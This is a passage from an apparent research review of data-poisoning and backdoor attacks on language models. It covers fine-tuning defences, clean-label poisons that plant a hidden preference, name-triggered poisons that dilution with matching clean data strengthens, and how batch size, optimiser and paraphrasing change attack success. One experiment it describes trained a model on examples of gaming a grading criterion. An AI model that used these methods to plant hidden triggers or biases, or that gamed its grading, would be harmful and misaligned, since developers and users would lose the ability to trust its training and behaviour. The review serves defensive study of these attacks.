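| None (Adam, learning rate 0.00002, batch size 32) | 100% | 92.3% |
| Weight decay of 0.00001 | 100% | 91.3% |
| SGD instead of Adam | 100% | 91.4% |
| Batch size 8 | 99.7% | 91.4% |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | 65.0% | 90.1% |
| Learning rate 0.00005 and batch size 8 | 63.1% | 90.7% |

The higher learning rate accounted for nearly all of the drop in the attack's success. Changing both the learning rate and the batch size also lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9%. The weight decay was very small, so its result is weak evidence about stronger regularisation. The defence was less reliable on another task, detecting offensive posts, where the same attack still succeeded every time after both changes.

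Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken a backdoor, depending on how the victim's gradient aligns with the attacker's, as in gradient matching. Here the victim trains only on clean data, so when the two gradients conflict, each step weakens the backdoor, and larger steps weaken it faster. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the victim's data contained the poisons, so larger steps taught the model the backdoor faster.

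Kurita and colleagues also prepared the poisoned weights with the victim's higher learning rate and smaller batches, but the attack didn't improve. The high learning rate itself, rather than the attacker's wrong guess about it, seems to have weakened the backdoor.

### Poisoned text that reads as harmless

The poisons in *Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), come much closer to being clean-label. They are short, ordinary answers to everyday requests, such as naming the capital of Spain, and they don't mention the subject that the attacker wants to promote. Models trained on them still came to favour that subject. The poisons looked benign to Draganov and colleagues, who didn't formally test whether other readers would notice anything. They usually poisoned the entire fine-tuning set, far more than an attacker with a 1% budget could.

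Success was measured by how often a model named the subject when asked for its favourite religion, president, leader or country. The attack worked in nearly all combinations of four subjects and four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. It also worked on three more models, but the results varied widely. Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan in 96% of answers and Catholicism in 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan in 6% and Catholicism in 38%. The same models trained on clean data never named either.

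Filtering the data rarely helped. A language model given an exact description of the attack removed at most 5.8% of the examples, and the remaining examples still had most of the original effect. A classifier trained on samples of the actual poisons stopped the attack for one of four subjects.

Diluting the poisons with clean data weakened them. In tests on Gemma-3 with Catholicism as the subject, the attack's success depended on the share of poisons, not their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisons and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000. Souly and colleagues had instead found that success depended on the number of poisons and hardly at all on their share.

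### When clean data makes a poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that diluting poisoned data with clean data can also strengthen the poison's effect. They instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, which produced lists containing no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, without the instruction, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

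The extra training steps don't explain this, because the same number of steps on the poisons alone had no effect. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, German answers rose from 0% with no poisons to a peak of 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, then fell back to 0% when all of it was poisoned. The clean data also had to resemble the poisons. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers reduced the rate to 0%.

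The number lists qualify as clean-label in the sense used here, since any list in the requested format is an acceptable answer. Some of the other poisons don't qualify. In one experiment, the model learned from examples of gaming a task's grading criterion, under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Clean examples raised its rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%. In another experiment, the poisons were outdated names of real birds, which a reader might or might not accept. Clean examples made the model much more likely to answer Michael like someone from the 19th century.

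### Why dilution has opposite effects

The main difference is probably the trigger. In the dilution test by Draganov and colleagues, nothing in the prompt distinguished poisons from clean examples, so the model was trained to respond to the same requests in conflicting ways. In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, only the poisons contained the name Michael. The model learned from the clean lists that number lists alone were no reason to use German, so it linked German to the name. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

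They describe this with a simple regression in which a model can attribute the planted behaviour to the task or to the trigger. With $n_p$ poisons and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the behaviour that it attributes to the trigger is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisons, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly regularisation discourages attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task is a far more prominent feature of the text than a single name. With their illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisons alone give $L\approx0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03.

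The same regression can account for the result of Draganov and colleagues if we remove the trigger. The model then has only the task to learn from, and it has to compromise between poisons that show the behaviour and clean examples that don't. For closely matching clean examples, the best fit keeps this share of the behaviour:

$$\frac{n_p}{n_p+n_c+a}$$

When $a$ is small, this is nearly the share of poisons in the data. It is about 40% both for 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples and for 4,000 among 10,000, which matches the finding that those mixtures worked equally well. Their training examples were everyday requests, which resemble the test questions much more than number lists do, so the behaviour could carry over to those questions without a trigger.

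The formula with a trigger also fits the near-constant poison counts. When matching clean data is plentiful, the last term is close to zero and $L$ approaches $1/(1+c/n_p)$, which depends only on the number of poisons. Souly and colleagues used a trigger in all their experiments, and their clean data was mostly similar text without the trigger.

This explanation is plausible but untested across the studies, which used different models and different kinds of text. Draganov and colleagues built a version in which a related word in the prompt brings out the hidden preference. It worked when half the data was clean, but they didn't vary that share. The regression also doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4b, another model that Clarke and colleagues tested, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisons and no clean data.

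### Settings that stop the hidden signal

The regression leaves out the optimiser and the batch size, and both made a large difference to the number-list poisons. With 500 poisons among 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B never learned the behaviour at batch sizes of 16, 32 or 64, but it did in one of three runs at 128 and clearly did in two of three at 256. Small batches usually contained no poison. With 500 poisons, quadrupling the clean lists from 50,000 to 200,000 also cut the highest rate of the behaviour in any run from 16% to 2%.

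Small batches don't protect against all poisons. The GPT-3.5-turbo experiments used a batch size of 1, and 50 to 90 openly German answers were still enough. The weak signal in the number lists may need clean examples in the same batch for contrast, but Clarke and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

Whether the attack worked on Gemma-3-4b depended on the optimiser. The model answered Michael in German at peak rates of 88% to 98% when trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, but never did when trained with plain SGD at any of three learning rates. Clarke and colleagues caution that the SGD runs may have trained the model too little.

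Those runs used adapters, small sets of extra weights that the victim trains while leaving the original model unchanged. Adapter size hardly mattered. When Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the model learned the behaviour in all nine runs but later lost it in six. They also used a lower learning rate for full fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adapter.

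### Paraphrasing and image augmentation

A victim can also alter the text before training. Draganov and colleagues had another language model rewrite every response in their poisoned data. The table compares how often the trained model named the attacker's subject after this rewriting, after a control that removed a random tenth of the data, and after the filter designed with knowledge of the attack.

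| Model | Subject | Random removal | Informed filter | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

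The filter lowered the average success rate from 58% to 51%. Paraphrasing lowered it to 36% and reduced success in seven of the eight cases. Draganov and colleagues call both reductions marginal, which is fair for the filter but not for paraphrasing. Each figure comes from about 50 versions of one question, so the increase for the United Kingdom on GPT-4.1 mini may be chance.

Random crops and flips had a larger effect on gradient matching, cutting its success by about two thirds when the attacker hadn't prepared for them. The percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because the image figures count attacks that changed one photograph's label, while the text figures count answers from a single model. Attackers can also prepare for crops and flips, but Draganov and colleagues don't report testing poisons designed to survive paraphrasing.

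Cropping as a defence leaves most of the attacker's pixels intact, but Draganov and colleagues paraphrased each response once before training, so the attacker's wording never reached the model. In that respect, paraphrasing is more like denoising an image than cropping one.
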